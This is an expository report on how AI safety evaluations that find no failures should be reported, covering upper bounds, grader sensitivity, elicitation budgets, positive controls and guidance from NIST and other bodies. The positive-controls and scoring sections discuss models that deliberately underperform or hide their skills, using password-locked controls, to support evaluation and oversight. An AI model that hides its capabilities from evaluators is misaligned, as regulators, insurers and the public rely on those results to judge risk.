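For AI agents, evaluators also limit each attempt, such as by setting a maximum number of steps or tokens. Luettgau and colleagues note that performance on agent tests often varies dramatically with the amount of reasoning, the number of attempts and the quality of the tools. More attempts can't make up for a limit that is too low. If a task takes at least 50 steps and the evaluators stop the agent after 30, it will fail however many times they run it. The resulting bound would be correct for success within 30 steps, but it wouldn't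 apply to an attacker who allows 100.

Evaluators can check whether an agent's budget is holding down its score by testing at several budgets. If the success rate rises with the budget and then levels off, a still larger budget may add little. When every success rate is zero, there is no trend to observe, so evaluators need a measure of partial progress, such as the number of stages the agent completed. An agent that completes two of ten stages on a small budget and seven on a larger one may finish the task if the budget is raised again, even though its success rate was zero both times. The UK AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a protocol for elicitation experiments and a case study on analysing records of agents' actions. Such records can show whether an agent ran out of steps, refused the task or lacked the skill.

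HiBayES can include elicitation settings in its statistical model. Evaluators could then estimate the separate effects of better tools, longer reasoning and instructions to underperform, instead of averaging over them. They would learn which of the settings they tried matter, but not what an untested technique would achieve.

### Using positive controls

When an evaluation finds no instances of a behaviour, a positive control helps readers judge whether the model lacks the behaviour or the test missed it. Evaluators test a model known to have the behaviour, using the same prompts, tools, limits and grader, and report how often they detect it. To build a control for a dangerous skill, they can train a model that has the skill to show it only when the prompt contains a password. They then test whether their elicitation methods bring out the skill without the password.

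Suppose the control can do all 40 tasks in a test when given the password, but the evaluators get it to do only 20 without it, so their procedure detects half of the skill. If the model under test then solves none of the 40 tasks, the upper bound on the share of similar tasks it would solve under this procedure is 7.2%. If it hides its skills as well as the control does, the bound on the share it could really do is about twice as high, at 14.4%. Allowing for uncertainty in the control result, in the same way as for a grader's sensitivity, raises the bound to 26%. If the control had solved none of the tasks without the password, the tested model's score of zero would give no useful bound on what it could really do.

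A control is useful only if its behaviour is about as hard to find as the behaviour being tested for. A model that misbehaves in every run will be caught in the first one, which shows that the grader works but not that the test can find rare misconduct. A control that misbehaves in 1% of runs is a better check, and a test with 100 runs has a 63% chance of catching it. Evaluators can learn more by using several controls with different rates.

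The main objection to an artificial control is that it may differ from a model that acquired the behaviour in ordinary training. A skill hidden behind a password might be easier or harder to recover than one a model conceals without having been trained to. The control also can't account for methods the evaluators never tried. These are good reasons to describe the control in detail and treat the adjusted bound as conditional on it, but a report without any control leaves readers to assume that the procedure would have found everything.

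Evaluators can also search directly for inputs or training changes that bring out the behaviour. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. Evaluators can use a positive control to measure how often a search misses, but they need a representative sample of queries to estimate how common the failures are in use.

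### Rates too low to check

To test a forecast, researchers must eventually observe the failures it predicts. Jones and colleagues forecast for samples at most about 1,000 times as large as the test, because creating millions or billions of queries would have cost too much. In one experiment they went up to 500,000 queries, but only by reusing queries from a pool of 100,000. They expect the trend to continue at larger scales, which is plausible, but they have no measurements there to confirm it.

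Kim, Gu and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to measure very low rates directly. To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate, an evaluator needs about 10 million runs. About 300,000 independent trials with no failures would be enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, but not how far below.

In school-level mathematics problems with varying numbers, a small set of values caused most of the errors. For one type of problem, certain values accounted for about 82% of all failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Testing such failure-prone values more often cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156, which would reduce 10 million runs to about 64,000.

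Safety evaluators would find this harder. Kim and colleagues could generate endless versions of a problem and check each answer automatically, and they had observed enough failures to learn where more were likely. When a safety test finds no failures, evaluators have none to guide them. They could look for weak points in an earlier model or in a version with its safeguards off, but they would have to assume that the new model fails in the same places.

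## Reporting proposals from researchers

Of the main research proposals for reporting evaluations, only Kaur's template specifically addresses tests that find no failures. The others cover results and uncertainty in general, so their value for such tests depends on whether reports that follow them give readers enough detail to calculate a bound.

### Miller's standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that evaluations are experiments and that researchers should analyse them as other sciences do. Both McCaslin and colleagues and Kaur cite this work. Miller, who works at Anthropic, makes five recommendations:

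- Calculate "standard errors of the mean using the Central Limit Theorem", which says that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve.
- Adjust the standard error when questions come in related groups.
- Reduce random variation by sampling several answers per question, or by reading the model's token probabilities.
- Compare two models question by question instead of comparing their overall scores.
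- Calculate whether a test is large enough to answer the question it is meant to answer.

He also suggests a layout for results, with the standard error in parentheses under each score and the number of questions and groups beside it. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, adjusting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

These formulas give a standard error of zero when a test has no failures. A developer who followed the layout after 0 failures in 1,000 questions would print "0.0% (0.0%)". Adjusting for groups would not change this, nor would sampling more answers if they all passed.

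The layout is still useful because it includes the counts, from which a reader can calculate an upper bound. The bound is 0.30% if the 1,000 questions are independent, and 1.5% if they form 200 groups that each pass or fail as a whole.

Token probabilities can reveal a risk that sampled answers miss. Suppose a model gives the harmful option an average probability of 0.1% on 200 multiple-choice questions. A run with one sampled answer per question has about an 82% chance of showing no failures, but the token probabilities show the 0.1% failure rate. Using token probabilities this way works only when the model answers without reasoning first.

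Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can change the average score. In safety tests, the change could be serious. Suppose a model answers yes or no to 520 harmful requests and gives "yes" a 10% probability on each. At the normal temperature, it would fail about 52 times. At a temperature of zero, it would always choose the likelier answer and fail 0 of 520 times. The resulting upper bound of 0.57% wouldn't apply to the model as people use it.

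### STREAM's criteria for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 of STREAM in August 2025. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, baseline performance, and interpretation of results. They started from an earlier checklist by one of them and revised their draft after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks, but not red teaming or studies of how much a model helps human participants, though an appendix includes preliminary advice on reporting those studies. They expect it would be relatively easy to extend the standard to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

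A report must state "the number of items that the model was assessed on". Only unique questions count, so a developer can't present ten runs of 48 questions as 480. If the developer used only part of a longer test, it must also explain how it chose the questions.

A report must include "confidence intervals (or other uncertainty measures) for performance statistics", and for full credit it must also give the number of runs. With this information, a reader can calculate two bounds. If a model solved none of 48 questions in any of ten runs, the upper bound on the share of similar questions it could solve at least once in ten attempts is 6.0%. The upper bound on its success rate per attempt, averaged over only these 48 questions, is 0.62%.

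McCaslin and colleagues let evaluators choose the uncertainty measure and list the standard error as an example. They require an "appropriate" measure, so a strict reader could refuse credit for a standard error of zero, but they don't specify what to report instead. They could fix this in one sentence by asking for an exact upper bound when the count is zero.

Three criteria cover elicitation. Developers must identify the model version they tested, list the active safeguards and any attempts to bypass them, and describe "the actions taken to surface the full range of model capabilities". Full credit requires details such as the temperature, token or time limits, and how rigorous the attempts to bypass safeguards were. In one of the standard's invented examples, a red team spends 240 hours over six weeks developing its techniques. If refusals affected the results, developers should say so,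 for example by giving the number of questions the model refused.

Another criterion is how far each evaluation "can show that a model lacks (or possesses) a capability of concern". For full credit, the developer must state which scores would rule the capability out and whether it chose them before the test. In the standard's example, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test rules out expert-level skill because human novices average 60%.

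This example should compare the threshold with the upper bound on the model's success rate instead of with its score. A model that answered 24 of 48 questions correctly would score 50%, but the 95% upper bound would be about 63%. The developer couldn't rule out a true rate at or above the 60% threshold, even though the score was below it. A separate criterion is whether the developer states what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. Stating this also makes it harder to move the threshold afterwards.

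The criterion on automated graders should likewise require developers to report how many known failures the grader caught. Readers need this figure to adjust a bound after a clean test. Developers must already say whether they checked the grader against people or another grader, and full credit requires a measure of agreement, such as a correlation, but that measure doesn't show how many known failures the grader caught.

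For each criterion, a report scores one point if it fully satisfies it, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. A report that gives "0% on 48 questions" with no interval, for example, can get full marks for sample size but gets nothing for uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, and information published elsewhere doesn't count. They checked that the scoring was consistent by having five people apply a late draft to two model reports. Reed and colleagues later compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard.

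The score measures how well a developer describes its tests, so a careful account of a weak evaluation could get full marks.

### Advice for people who design or run tests

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They found that 79% used the share of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Although 94% acknowledged uncertainty, most did so only in a disclaimer. In response, they wrote a 37-item checklist for benchmark designers.

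Under one item, designers should report an "observed rate" or "failure frequency" and 'reserve "probability" for calibrated estimates'. This is good advice when a test finds no failures. Designers can then accurately report that "the observed failure rate was 0% in 520 prompts", but the test can't show that "the probability of failure is 0%".

Another item, which Yu and colleagues mark as low effort, is to report "confidence intervals, standard errors, or worst-case bounds for main metrics". A worst-case bound would work well for a count of zero, but the item equally accepts a standard error, so a designer could satisfy it by reporting a margin of zero. A reader would need the number of prompts to correct that margin, and the checklist has no item for it.

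Yu and colleagues also suggest multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by the share of real queries that fall into the same category. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of prompts about violence and extremism, a failure rate of 19.4%. Such requests made up 0.79% of a sample of real conversations, so failures in this category would account for about 0.15% of all queries. The paper's table instead lists 1.15% for this category, and 0.12% for sexual content, where the formula gives 0.90%. The results for the two categories may have been mixed up. The general finding still holds, because the corrected figures also vary by orders of magnitude across categories.

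If a model refuses every prompt, this calculation gives zero however common the requests are. Designers could use the upper bound on the failure rate instead. After 0 failures in 520 independent prompts about violence, that bound would be 0.57%. Multiplying it by the 0.79% of queries that are about violence gives about 1 in 22,000 queries. This assumes that the test prompts resemble real requests about violence and that the 0.79% share is accurate.

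The paper also proposes treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in real use, then adding a safety margin. If a test finds no failures, the lower bound is zero, which rules out no level of risk. Even when a test does find failures, the bound can be wrong, because a benchmark full of hostile prompts may produce a higher failure rate than ordinary use does.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers more of the evaluation process, with suggestions for designing, implementing, running and documenting tests of general-purpose AI, including benchmarks and studies with human participants. According to McCaslin and colleagues, its reporting measures include registering the analysis in advance, specifying prompting techniques and computing budgets, and giving baseline scores for comparison. A clean result from testing an AI agent is hard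 to interpret without the computing budget.

### Kaur's template, filled in for an invented test

Kaur's template has 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each harm category and each model. They fall into five groups:

- what the developer tested and how many failures it found
- the upper bound and the effect of related prompts
- the standards the developer chose for judging the result
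- how strongly the result favours an acceptable model over an unsafe one
- what the developer can claim, and whether the result applies beyond the test

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 requests for help with financial fraud and finds no failures. The prompts form 200 families of five rewordings, and the model answers each prompt once. Based on earlier tests, the developer assumes the correlation within a family is at most 0.2. It wants to distinguish an unsafe failure rate of 1% from an acceptable rate of 0.5%, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The table shows how the developer could fill in the template.

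| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Help with financial fraud for unskilled users | Test plan |
| Elicitation procedure | Fixed prompts | Test plan |
| Trial unit | Prompt | Test plan |
| Number of trials | 1,000 | Logs |
| Failures | 0 | Logs |
| Answers per prompt | 1 | Logs |
| Correlation within families | 0.2 | Earlier tests that had failures |
| Effective sample size | 556 | Calculation |
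| Exact upper bound | 0.30% | Calculation |
| Bound adjusted for related prompts | 0.42% | Calculation |
| Smallest difference to detect | 1% compared with 0.5% | Decision before the test |
| Power to detect it | About 36%, with 1,000 prompts for each of two models | Calculation |
| Evidence required | Factor of 100, starting from even odds | Judgement |
| Failure rate of an unsafe model | 1%, assumed | New test on a positive control |
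| Failure rate of an acceptable model | 0.5%, assumed | New test on an acceptable model |
| Evidence per trial | 0.0073 bits | Calculation |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0065, or a factor of 154 in favour of the lower rate | Calculation |
| Claim supported | Shifts the odds towards safety by at least 100 | Kaur's list of claims |
| Similarity to real use | Blank | New comparison with real requests and attacks |
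| Consistency across rewordings | Blank | New tests with translated, encoded and other versions |
| Results on unfamiliar attacks | Blank | New tests with attacks left out of development |
| Harm too rare for a benchmark? | No | Judgement |

The developer can complete the first six fields from its test plan and logs, then calculate the exact bound immediately. Five other fields need new measurements, although Kaur says the template requires no data that a laboratory doesn't already have. The paper later lists as a limitation that evaluators must estimate the failure rates of both unsafe and acceptable models.

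The "claim supported" field holds one of five claims. The weakest is a 95% upper bound, which any number of trials can support, and the strongest is that the result shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that the strongest claim requires 915 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is set at 1%, so the invented test supports it. If the rate were set at 0.1%, even a shift by a factor of two would require 1,386 prompts, and the same test would support only an upper bound. A developer could strengthen its claim by choosing a higher unsafe rate, so a report needs to justify that choice.

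The factor of 154 also assumes that all 1,000 prompts are independent. Kaur includes an adjusted version of the upper bound but not of the likelihood ratio. Applying the same beta-binomial model to both failure rates reduces the factor to about 35. That is below the developer's requirement of 100, so the claim drops to a shift by a factor of ten.

The template uses the letter m for the number of answers per prompt and again in the formula for effective sample size, where it should mean the size of a prompt family. A developer who mistakenly entered 1, the number of answers per prompt, in the formula would get an effective sample size of 1,000 instead of 556.

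The positive control causes another problem for tests with fixed prompts. Suppose the developer's control is a model without safety training that complies with 30% of the requests. Entering 30% as the unsafe rate would produce a factor of more than 10^150 in favour of safety. This would confirm that the new model is very different from the control, which was already clear, but would do little to show whether the new model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%.

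Controls work better for red-team campaigns. Kaur asks for the procedure's success rate against the control instead of the hours, tools or computing power used. But if no suitable control exists, readers need the description of effort that McCaslin and colleagues ask for. The template also has no fields for the scoring rule, the grader's sensitivity or the safeguards in place, all of which can change the result.

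### Objections to detailed reporting

Long templates take time to complete and can make the main result hard to find. Kaur's template would need 220 entries for a model tested in ten harm categories. Under STREAM, a single test with an automated grader and a human baseline must meet 18 criteria, plus five that a report can address once for all its tests. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many criteria take only a few sentences. They also provide a three-page form and suggest that a clear checklist may save developers time. That saving is plausible for facts that a developer already has, and much of the text about elicitation can cover several tests.

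Burden is a stronger objection when a reporting field requires new experiments. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without excessive burden. By that standard, every developer should publish its counts and bounds, because doing so takes almost no effort. A positive control is worth running when a clean result is a main reason for releasing a model, but not for every minor test. Yu and colleagues help designers make such choices by marking each checklist item as low, medium or high effort. They also warn that the more expensive items could widen the gap between well-funded and poorly funded research groups.

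A full account of how evaluators bypassed safeguards might help attackers do the same, and a sample question about a pathogen could reveal what an attacker needs to learn. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive details if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. Readers would have to trust the statement, but they would know that someone outside the company had seen the evidence.

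This objection is weak when applied to the numbers, because the number of prompts, the upper bound and the hours spent on attacks reveal almost nothing about how to cause harm. A developer could withhold every prompt in a biological weapons test and still publish "0 of 400".

Other fields require values that nobody can establish. Kaur sets the required evidence from the prior odds that the model is unsafe and the relative loss from a wrong release. Kaur says the threshold therefore follows from the stated risk tolerance and isn't arbitrary, but someone still has to choose the odds. In the fraud example, a developer that starts with even odds needs a factor of 100, so the adjusted result of 35 fails. If the developer starts with odds of nine to one that its model is acceptable, it needs a factor of only about 11, and the same result passes.

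A developer could avoid this problem by publishing the likelihood ratio for several pairs of failure rates and letting readers supply their own prior odds. A regulator that has to make a decision could state its own prior odds and how serious it considers each kind of error.

The rate at which a procedure finds failures in acceptable models is also hard to measure, because evaluators must first agree that a model is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on that rate, which understates the strength of a clean result. This is reasonable if evaluators have tested such a model many times. With only a few tests, the bound could be so high that a clean result gives almost no evidence that the model is acceptable.

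### A shorter template

A shorter template could keep the facts that readers can't work out for themselves and drop values that depend on disputed assumptions. For the fraud test, the developer could write:

- **Test:** requests for help with financial fraud; any usable instruction counts as a failure.
- **Model:** release version, with its usual safety training and no external filter.
- **Result:** 0 failures in 1,000 prompts, one answer each, in 200 families of five.
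- **Upper bound:** 0.30%, 95% one-sided Clopper-Pearson; 0.42% with a beta-binomial model and a correlation of 0.2.
- **Elicitation:** fixed English prompts, no tools, normal temperature, 40 hours of prompt writing.
- **Detection check:** the grader caught 57 of 60 known failures from an earlier model.
- **Claim:** the failure rate on prompts of this kind is below 1%, a threshold set before the test.

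Allowing for uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity raises the adjusted bound to about 0.6%, so the claim still holds. For a red-team campaign, the detection check would also include the number of successful attacks on a positive control.

This version omits the effective sample size, because the adjusted bound accounts for related prompts better. It also omits the prior odds, the evidence per trial and the power to detect a difference from another model, which matters only if the developer compares the two. Tests with reworded prompts or unfamiliar attacks would have separate entries with their own counts.

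The template draws on several proposals because each leaves out something a reader needs after a clean test. The table compares four of them.

| Proposal | Number of trials | Unit of trial | Uncertainty | Elicitation effort | Count of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Questions and groups | Question | Standard error, adjusted for groups | Not among the five recommendations | No special rule; formulas give a margin of zero |
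| McCaslin and colleagues | Unique questions; number of runs for full credit | Question, or subtask for agents | Confidence interval, standard error or another measure | Model version, safeguards, methods and limits | No special rule |
| Yu and colleagues | No item | No item | Confidence interval, standard error or worst-case bound | Model settings and system prompt, but not effort | No special rule |
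| Kaur | Exact count | Prompt, campaign or repeated run | Exact bound and a bound adjusted for related prompts | Type of procedure and its success rate on a positive control | The template's main purpose |

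## Guidance from standards bodies and safety institutes

Public bodies that advise on AI evaluations ask evaluators to report uncertainty, and some give detailed advice on elicitation. But neither the International Network nor the Canadian government explains what to report when a test finds no failures. NIST's draft guidance includes a similar general request, and the provisions that commenters quote from it include no rule for tests that find no failures.

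### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

NIST released the initial public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network was still citing that draft in July, and NIST appears not to have published a final version. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the draft. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

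The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 contains nine voluntary practices for setting objectives, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. It covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft focuses mainly on capabilities, though many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness.

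Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft identifies two sources of variation, the same two that Keller and colleagues separate in NIST AI 800-3. A model may answer the same item differently on each attempt, and a different set of items would produce a different score. For n items with k attempts at each, the usual formula adds the two sources together:

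variance of the average score = (variance between items)/n + (variance between attempts at the same item)/(nk)

After a run with no failures, the ordinary estimates of both terms are zero. The recommendation, as Smith describes it, would let an evaluator report either standard errors, which would give "0% ± 0%", or an exact confidence interval, which would give a useful upper limit.

NIST also cautions that the analysis may not account for factors, such as prompt format, that can change the results. Suppose evaluators write 520 prompts, 52 in each of ten formats, and see no failures. If the format alone determines whether the model fails, the effective sample size is ten, and the upper bound on the share of similar formats that cause failures is 26%. With a single format, the bound would be 95%.

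In Practice 3.2, on sharing details and data, NIST suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each item as well as overall statistics, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. When a run finds no failures, every item has the same score, but a list of the items still lets readers count them and identify groups of related prompts.

Transcripts reveal more, including failures that the grader missed. The Princeton researchers used a language model to check transcripts of customer-service agents against a set of rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which they say final accuracy scores alone would have hidden. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-society groups, describes a similar experience. When the alliance tested how language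 models recommend houses to buyers, its staff found invented answers and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

### Budgets and performance optimisation

NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation" and lists it among its principles for test design, alongside comparability, external validity and cost control. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, an organisation that campaigns for independent checks on AI agents, praises the draft for covering limits on an agent's tokens, time and cost, and rules for when to stop open-ended tasks. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), a French-language news article, gives 500,000 tokens, weighted between input and output, as an example of such a limit. It adds that evaluators should document settings such as temperature and reasoning effort.

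A token limit lets evaluators compare models fairly, since no model can win by using far more computation than the others. But the same limit can be too low to support a claim that a model lacks a capability, since an attacker may let the agent run for longer. A developer that wants to make this claim should therefore base the limit on how many tokens an attacker could pay for, and state the limit beside the result.

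### Rare and severe failures

In Practice 1.1, NIST notes that high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The Princeton researchers want Practice 3.1 to reflect this by recommending that evaluators report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. They argue that an average and its standard error can hide this information, and that frequent harmless failures may be easier to accept than rare catastrophic ones. NFHA and its co-signatories also focus on worst cases. They ask NIST to require testing for discriminatory outputs when developers deploy a system in a field covered by civil rights law. Their letter doesn't discuss uncertainty.

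Reporting failures by severity would show zero counts for some severity levels even in tests that found failures. Suppose an agent makes ten minor errors and no severe ones in 1,000 trials. The overall failure rate is 1.0%, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, and the usual standard error works reasonably well. For severe errors, the same formula gives "0% ± 0%", but the upper bound is 0.30%. If a severe error means deleting a customer's database and the agent does 10,000 jobs a month, a rate of 0.30% would result in about 30 deletions.

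The Princeton researchers' request would make this gap easier to see but wouldn't fill it. When testing produces no severe failures, the worst observed outcome is a minor error, and the severity distribution has nothing in its top category. Evaluators would still need to calculate an upper bound for that category.

The Princeton researchers' comment also mentions aviation, which offers a better model. Aircraft systems must meet a specific reliability target for each category of consequence before they enter service. An AI developer could likewise set a threshold of 2% for minor errors and 0.1% for severe ones. In the example, ten minor errors in 1,000 trials give an upper bound of 1.7%, which meets the first threshold. Showing that the system meets the second would take 2,995 trials without a severe error.

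### Qualified claims and the people who read them

Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should qualify their claims. According to Smith, NIST advises evaluators not to generalise beyond what the benchmark was designed to measure. The Princeton researchers would add that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability. Evaluators should be equally careful when claiming that a model lacks a capability. For example, they should write "The model solved none of 40 tasks in one attempt each, with no internet access" rather than "the model can't hack".

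The Box Commons points out that some people who rely on these claims may not understand confidence intervals. It says two insurers, Armilla AI and Relm Insurance, already use evaluation data to price AI liability cover, and it suggests translating statistical results into risk summaries.

A zero count is especially easy to misinterpret. Suppose an insurer covers an assistant that had 0 failures in 520 test requests and will receive 10,000 similar requests a year. If the insurer reads "0%" as an estimate, it will expect no failures. At the 95% upper bound of 0.57%, there would be about 57 failures a year. Neither figure is a good basis for a price. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian posterior mean is 0.19%, or about 19 failures a year, and an insurer with better prior evidence could improve on that estimate. The evaluation report should give the count and the bound so that the insurer can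 do this calculation.

### The International Network's scope

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best-practice advice for third-party evaluators in July 2026. The Network intends the document to complement NIST's draft, particularly on elicitation. The document covers uncertainty in one item on a list of common problems to check while debugging an evaluation, where the Network asks for "appropriate uncertainty quantification, such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals". The document has no rule for zero counts. The Network also leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, which excludes any rule on what a clean result can support.

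The Network excludes several other subjects, including many of the tests most likely to produce zeros. It leaves out safeguard tests and red teaming, even automated checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so it offers no advice written for a test that finds 0 failures in 520 AdvBench prompts. It also leaves out propensity tests, which look for behaviour that may be very rare. The Network says many of its practices also apply to tests of AI agents, but it refers evaluators to other documents for problems specific to agents.

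That leaves mostly capability tests with multiple-choice or open-ended questions. On a multiple-choice test, a score of zero is more likely to reveal a fault than a lack of knowledge. A model that guesses at random on 48 questions with four options has about a one in a million chance of getting them all wrong. If it scores zero, it probably refused to answer, gave its answers in a format the grader couldn't read, or deliberately avoided the right answers. A model that knows nothing should score about 25%, so evaluators who want to claim that a model lacks a capability should compare its score with the guessing rate instead of zero.

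A model can score a genuine zero on open-ended questions, but its score also depends on how evaluators combine repeated attempts. The Network asks them to document this choice because it changes what the test measures. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of solving each of 100 dangerous tasks on any attempt, and evaluators give it five attempts at each. The table shows the expected score under three ways of combining the attempts.

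| How evaluators score five attempts | Expected score | Chance that the whole test reads 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 10% | Practically none |
| Solved at least once | 41% | Practically none |
| Solved in most attempts | 0.9% | 42% |

Scoring by majority makes sense for a product that has to work reliably, but it could miss a dangerous skill that an attacker could get from the model by trying again. The Network suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment, and the "at least once" score is the closest option here.

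### The International Network's advice on elicitation

In its section on elicitation, the Network tells evaluators to record every change they make to prompts and settings, why they made it and how it affected the results. They should also list the settings they tried and discarded. These records are very important when the final run doesn't show the capability being tested. If the model succeeded once under a prompt that the evaluators later dropped, it can do the task, and reporting only the final run would be misleading.

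The Network also recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets, and refers readers to UK AISI's elicitation protocol for the details:

- An exploratory set of about two to five items, for trying things out by hand.
- A tuning set with 70–80% of the items, for improving prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set with 20–30% of the items, which evaluators use only for the final result.

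Using separate data to develop and test an elicitation method prevents evaluators from tuning the method to particular questions and then reporting an inflated score on the same questions. The Network calls failure to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

If evaluators split 520 items this way, only 104 to 156 remain for the final test, and the upper bound after a result of zero rises from 0.57% to between 1.9% and 2.8%. To claim a rate below 1% after such a result, they would need 299 items in the final test, or about 1,000 to 1,500 in total. The Network says its percentages are rules of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. Evaluators who expect a result of zero should therefore first decide how many final trials they need, then tune on the remaining items.

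Evaluators may also be able to use the tuning items as evidence. When they tune a method to bring out a dangerous skill, overfitting makes the skill look more common on the tuning items than it is. If the final method still produces no successes on those items, tuning can't be the reason for the zero. Any error from counting the tuning items as well should therefore make the bound more cautious. Overfitting has the opposite effect when a developer tunes a safeguard to stop failures. A zero on the tuning prompts is then weak evidence about new prompts, so the developer needs separate data.

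Some of the Network's other advice addresses causes of a false zero. It recommends that evaluators report whether safeguards were on, and describe any attempts to bypass them and what effect those attempts had. It also recommends recording which company served the model, because providers may run the same model at lower precision or with a shorter input limit, and it could then fail tasks it would otherwise complete.

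To catch this problem, the Network suggests running the exploratory set and checking that the results are broadly consistent with published scores. With so few items, this check is weak. A model that normally scores 50% would fail every item a quarter of the time on a two-item set, and about 3% of the time on a five-item set. The check also requires a published score above zero, so evaluators of a dangerous skill may first have to check the model on an ordinary benchmark of similar difficulty.

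The Network refers evaluators to UK AISI's work on cyber tasks, which found higher success rates with larger budgets. It leaves open whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computation can count as good practice. For a claim that a model lacks a skill, the answer should depend on whether the reduced version detects the skill in a positive control as often as the full version does.

### Canada's advice on confidence intervals

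ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an undated post on the website of Canada's innovation department, is part of a series by members of the International Network. Its advice applies to all kinds of evaluation, including red teaming, which the Network's own document does not cover. It proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals" and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

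The post doesn't name the method, but these figures match the Wilson interval. The usual standard error would have given 76% to 90%. The difference hardly matters for a score of 83, but it matters a great deal for 0 of 100, where the Wilson method gives an upper limit of 3.7% and the usual standard error gives a margin of zero. An evaluator who used the example's method would therefore report a sensible limit after a test with no failures, but one who followed only the general advice might not. ISED could remove the ambiguity by naming the method and adding a second example with no failures.

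ISED also describes the interval as the range of scores to expect if evaluators repeated the test with similar questions. The interval is slightly too narrow for that, because the repeated test has its own sampling error. On average, only about five in six repeat scores would fall inside a 95% interval.

The post warns readers not to conclude that a model with a score of 87 is better than one with 83 when their intervals overlap. The same warning applies when one of the scores is zero. Suppose one model has no failures in 100 prompts and another has four. Their Wilson intervals, 0% to 3.7% and 1.6% to 9.8%, overlap. If the two models had the same failure rate, all four failures would come from one of them about 12% of the time, so a developer couldn't use this result to claim that the model with no failures is safer.

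On elicitation, ISED asks evaluators to explain what kind of use the test represents. It distinguishes a user who makes one attempt from an attacker who asks for the same thing in hundreds of different ways. Finding no problems in single attempts may be reassuring about the user but still reveal little about what the attacker could obtain.

ISED also recognises that an automated judge that counts refusals may make systematic mistakes, and asks evaluators to disclose how far people checked its work. It doesn't ask for the share of known failures that the judge caught, which readers need to adjust a bound for these mistakes. Evaluators should not publish attack methods that could help someone misuse a model, but ISED suggests sharing them securely with developers or government institutes. The public should still get a general description of the test.

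### European and Singaporean guidance

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. All three matter for a clean result, but none specifically addresses zero counts.

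Internal validity, in ordinary scientific use, means that the result reflects what the evaluators set out to test and not a flaw in the test. A finding of zero failures lacks internal validity if the grader misses most failures. External validity means that the result carries over to real use.

Reproducibility is easier to demonstrate, but it can give false confidence. If a second team runs the same 520 prompts and also finds no failures, it has reproduced the result but learned nothing about other prompts. If it draws 520 new prompts of the same kind and finds no failures, the combined upper bound falls from 0.57% to 0.29%. A developer that wants stronger evidence should therefore ask the second team to run new prompts, with or without the original ones.

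Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes a *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The International Network refers evaluators to it for more detail on running several trials per item, starting with a small run to limit costs, and choosing between automated graders. The kit covers testing of applications, which may combine a model with instructions, filters and other software, so a test that finds no problems applies to the whole combination.

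### A draft standard for public documentation

NIST is also working on a standard that could affect how developers publish their results. The draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), proposes templates for documenting datasets and models. NIST released it in July, asked for comments by 16 September, and plans to submit the finished version to the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.

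The standard would be voluntary, so a developer would have to meet it only if it claimed to conform. The standard could still be more influential than general advice, because readers could check a claim of conformity against a fixed list of requirements.

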